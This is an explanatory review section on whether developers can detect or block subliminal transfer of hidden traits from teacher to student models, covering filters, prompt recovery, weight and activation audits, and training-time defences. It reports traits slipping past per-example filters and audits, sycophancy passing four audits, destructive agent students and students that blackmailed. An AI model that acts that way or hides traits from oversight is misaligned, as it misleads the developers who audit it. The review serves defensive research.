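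## Can developers detect or block the transfer?

Developers can often detect a hidden trait if they have the right model's weights, and several changes to training weaken the transfer. But most of the evidence comes from tests with planted preferences for animals. Reading or filtering the training data is not enough.

### Why filters miss the signal

A filter that judges examples one at a time misses the signal in number lists, because the signal is a slight change in how often the teacher makes each choice. Prose can carry such a signal too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals while a system prompt told it to love a particular animal. A judge model discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining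 paraphrases named it 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on an unprompted teacher's output. The increase was 11.1 points for the eagle, and there was no clear effect for the owl.

The dolphin result was almost the same, at 18.1 points, when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. Searching those paraphrases for praise of dolphins would have found almost nothing.

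Filtering can also add a signal through which examples it keeps. In the agent experiments by Dang and colleagues, students tended to be more destructive when the filter had removed more of the teacher's plans, although a strongly biased teacher would cause both the extra removals and the destructive behavior. If the trait passes through which tasks remain, a developer could check every remaining plan and find nothing wrong.

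Banning a suspicious format may not help. *A balloon effect* (2026), which tested six formats without words, including punctuation and DNA-like strings, reports that blocking one channel can leave a trait free to pass through another. Looking for unusual characters also produces false alarms. Even two teachers with neutral prompts differed in 8 to 40 habits of character use unless the researchers set a noise threshold.

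A monitor could instead compare how probable the data are with and without a prompt for the suspected trait:

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x,s_{\text{cat}})-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$$

This works only if $\theta$ is close to the teacher's weights, because a cat prompt shifts the probabilities of numbers differently in every network. The same test run on a different base model would give meaningless results. Even with the right weights, the developer would have to guess the trait before testing for it.

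### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

Hu and colleagues avoid the guess by searching for the prompt that best explains the data. With the model's weights frozen, the expected training loss for a system prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

where $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt. The last term measures how far the two prompts' predictions differ and is never negative, so no prompt can do better than the teacher's own.

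Nobody can try every prompt, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search in three steps:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors and adjusts them until the model predicts the data well.
2. It asks the same model, with those vectors in place, to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of the data in each round.

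On lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which was given examples from the data and the score of every prompt it proposed, identified it in none. The difference partly reflects GPT-5.4-mini's lack of access to gradients, so the comparison doesn't only measure how well a model can identify the animal by reading the data.

SALVE needs the dataset and the base model's weights, but not a trained student. It often identified the trait even when students trained on the data didn't acquire it, so a detection doesn't prove that transfer will happen. When the researchers diluted the biased lists, SALVE started identifying the animal at about the same level of dilution at which students started to prefer it.

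SALVE was much less reliable for steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, its search included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected a different prompt. This matters because a developer's real teacher usually gets its quirks from training, and a single prompt may describe those quirks poorly.

Hu and colleagues also tested traits other than preferences, using pairs of better and worse answers that another method had selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an auditing model could usually identify the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never revealed a trait. The selected pairs affected unrelated models too, so SALVE can also detect some traits that don't depend on a shared base. But each dataset with a trait had only one, planted deliberately,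 and a real dataset may change a model in many ways at once.

### Reading the student's weights

A developer who has the student but not its training data can examine what fine-tuning changed. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, do this with a "weight lens". For each candidate word $w$, they find the direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents it in the base model's activations. They then score the word by how strongly the student's LoRA updates $\Delta W_m$ write along that direction:

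$$s(w)=\sum_m \big\|\hat\tau_w^{\top}\Delta W_m\big\|^2$$

The sum covers the adapted matrices that write to the activations in the chosen layers. The method needs the adapter and the base model, but it doesn't have to run the student.

The students came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a text-and-image model, and each had trained on 100,000 number lists. The lens ranked the trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. When it missed, the word it ranked first was close in meaning to the trait, with "kitten" for cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no trait, so the researchers compared the scores with those of ten neutral students. The scores separated the two groups almost perfectly.

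The lens worked less well when the teacher hated the animal or colour. Negative words such as "coward" ranked first, and the trait was not in the top ten for any of 19 students. Repeatedly removing the top word's direction and ranking the words again revealed the trait for 10 of the 19. The tests covered animals, colours, patterns and art styles, but no harmful behaviour. A tendency to flatter users in some situations may not correspond to any single word, so the lens might miss it.

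### Comparing activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning by running both on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaging the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it had learned. They then gave GPT-5 the results and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning.

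Using activation results and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified at least the broad purpose of 91% of 33 test models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Only one of the 33 was a subliminal learning model, a Qwen model with a preference for cats, and GPT-5 identified it without asking any questions. Six others had been trained on harmful advice, and the activation results alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of them.

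This method needs the weights of both models, and it probably works much worse on realistic training runs. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the readable trace, and broad chat training left little or none. A company that distils a model on a varied dataset might therefore find no trace.

### Finding an unknown trait and removing it

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use varied data to their advantage. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher generate datasets for several tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The skills learned should differ from task to task, while a trait of the teacher should appear in every update to about the same degree. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight update and $S$ measures how the updates vary around it, the estimated trait direction is proportional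 to

$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

This gives more weight to directions that vary less. Suppose three updates contain a skill with strengths 2, 5 and 8, and a trait with strengths 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1. The skill has a mean of 5 and a variance of 6, so its score is 5/6, or about 0.8. The trait has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.02, so its score is 50.

Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks that included number lists, code, maths and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In the cases they show, removing it at the right strength eliminated the preference without hurting the student's performance on its task. Pushing the student far along the same direction made it mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could use this method to find out what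 the trait was.

This requires about ten fine-tuning runs, although each used only 10,000 examples. STIFLE always returns some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a trait. The teacher also had the same system prompt for every task, which probably made its preference unusually consistent. A backdoor that appears only on some tasks would be harder to find.

### Behaviour that passes every audit

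Sycophancy may be harder to detect than a favourite animal. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), students trained on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities, with words of agreement and correction left out of the loss, still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Four audits in two model families failed to detect it. Madl also tested whether a developer could predict transfer before training, by checking whether the student's first update points towards the teacher's weights. This worked very well in the toy digit network, but no such check was reliable in language models.

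### Preventing the transfer

Auditing the teacher before it writes any data is the simplest precaution. Gisler and colleagues recommend this and tracking which model wrote which data, but tested neither. The teacher usually shows the trait more strongly than the student, and one audit covers everything the teacher writes. An audit can still miss a behaviour that nobody thought to test, and a clean result doesn't guarantee that the student will behave well, since the Gemini students blackmailed more often than their teachers.

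Choosing a teacher with a different base model greatly weakens transfer through number lists, but developers can't do this when they merge specialist models or have a model learn from earlier checkpoints.

Mixing data from several sources dilutes a trait but doesn't remove it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, found that pooling datasets kept more of each source's unwanted behaviour than their alternative, which keeps only what the sources share. They fine-tune one model per source and use the models jointly to generate new answers, token by token. If every model has raised a token's probability above the base model's, the method uses the smallest increase. If some models have raised it and others have lowered it, the token keeps its base probability. They then train a fresh student on the new answers.

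Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 2%, one source model gives it 30% and the other still gives it 2%. Averaging the source models would give 16%, while the consensus rule gives 2%, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. In a subliminal test of the rule, one source carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. The student's combined preference for the two animals was 0.55 percentage points above the base model's, and it kept 86% of the habit both sources taught, ending answers with a joke. In a separate test, three of four source models had trained on bad medical advice, and the students gave bad advice in at most 5% of answers.

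This method needs a fine-tuning run for each source, new answers for the whole dataset and reliable records of where the data came from. It also needs at least one source without the trait. If a company's own earlier model wrote every dataset, every source would share that model's quirks.

Rewriting the answers with a second model may break up a hidden pattern, but the student then learns from the rewriter's text. A rewriter that shares the student's base could therefore add its own quirks, since the dolphin experiment passed on a trait purely through paraphrasing. An unrelated rewriter should destroy most of a private signal, though this is an inference. Draganov and colleagues found that traits carried by ordinary text survived 11 data-level defences, including rewriting every answer with another model.

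Rewording only the prompts takes less work but isn't reliable. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tried it on maths solutions in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, and many students still acquired the trait. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly, and freezing more layers reduced its maths ability further.

What worked better was a penalty on how far the student's predictions move from the base model's:

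$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on the data}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and then falls to zero. Across five models trained on number lists, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points instead of 3.0. With maths solutions, it rose by 0.9 points instead of 3.3, while maths accuracy improved by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. The loss in maths accuracy was larger for Llama-3-8B, which gained 27.5 points instead of 34.8.

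This result is compatible with the finding that regularization strengthens subliminal learning, because the penalties in those experiments limited the size of the weight changes, which still leaves room for a simple trait. This penalty limits changes in the student's predictions, which carry the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, and they couldn't test misalignment because they failed to pass it on reliably in the first place.

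| Measure | Main cost | Against a signal private to one base model | Against a trait carried by ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the teacher | One evaluation per teacher | Should help if the audit covers the trait | Should help if the audit covers the trait |
| Use a teacher with a different base | Rules out merging specialists and reusing earlier checkpoints | Works well | Little help |
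| Mix in other models' data | More data, and weaker transfer of wanted skills | Dilutes the trait | Dilutes the trait |
| Train on what sources agree on | A fine-tuning run per source, plus new answers | Worked on animal preferences | Worked on bad medical advice |
| Rewrite answers with an unrelated model | Generating the dataset again | Should help, but lacks a direct test | Failed |
| Penalise early changes in predictions | Extra computation at each step and some lost skill | Worked on animal preferences | Stopped a student from copying its teacher's French |
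| Remove the shared direction (STIFLE) | About ten fine-tuning runs | Worked on animal preferences | Untested |

Changing the teacher's base model and rewriting with an unrelated model are the only two of these measures that rely on the transfer being dependent on the base model. The others act on the teacher's behaviour or on what the student learns, so they could work however the trait is passed on. For ordinary text, a developer can also replace the answers that matter with another teacher's, as in the blackmail experiments, but must first work out which ones they are.
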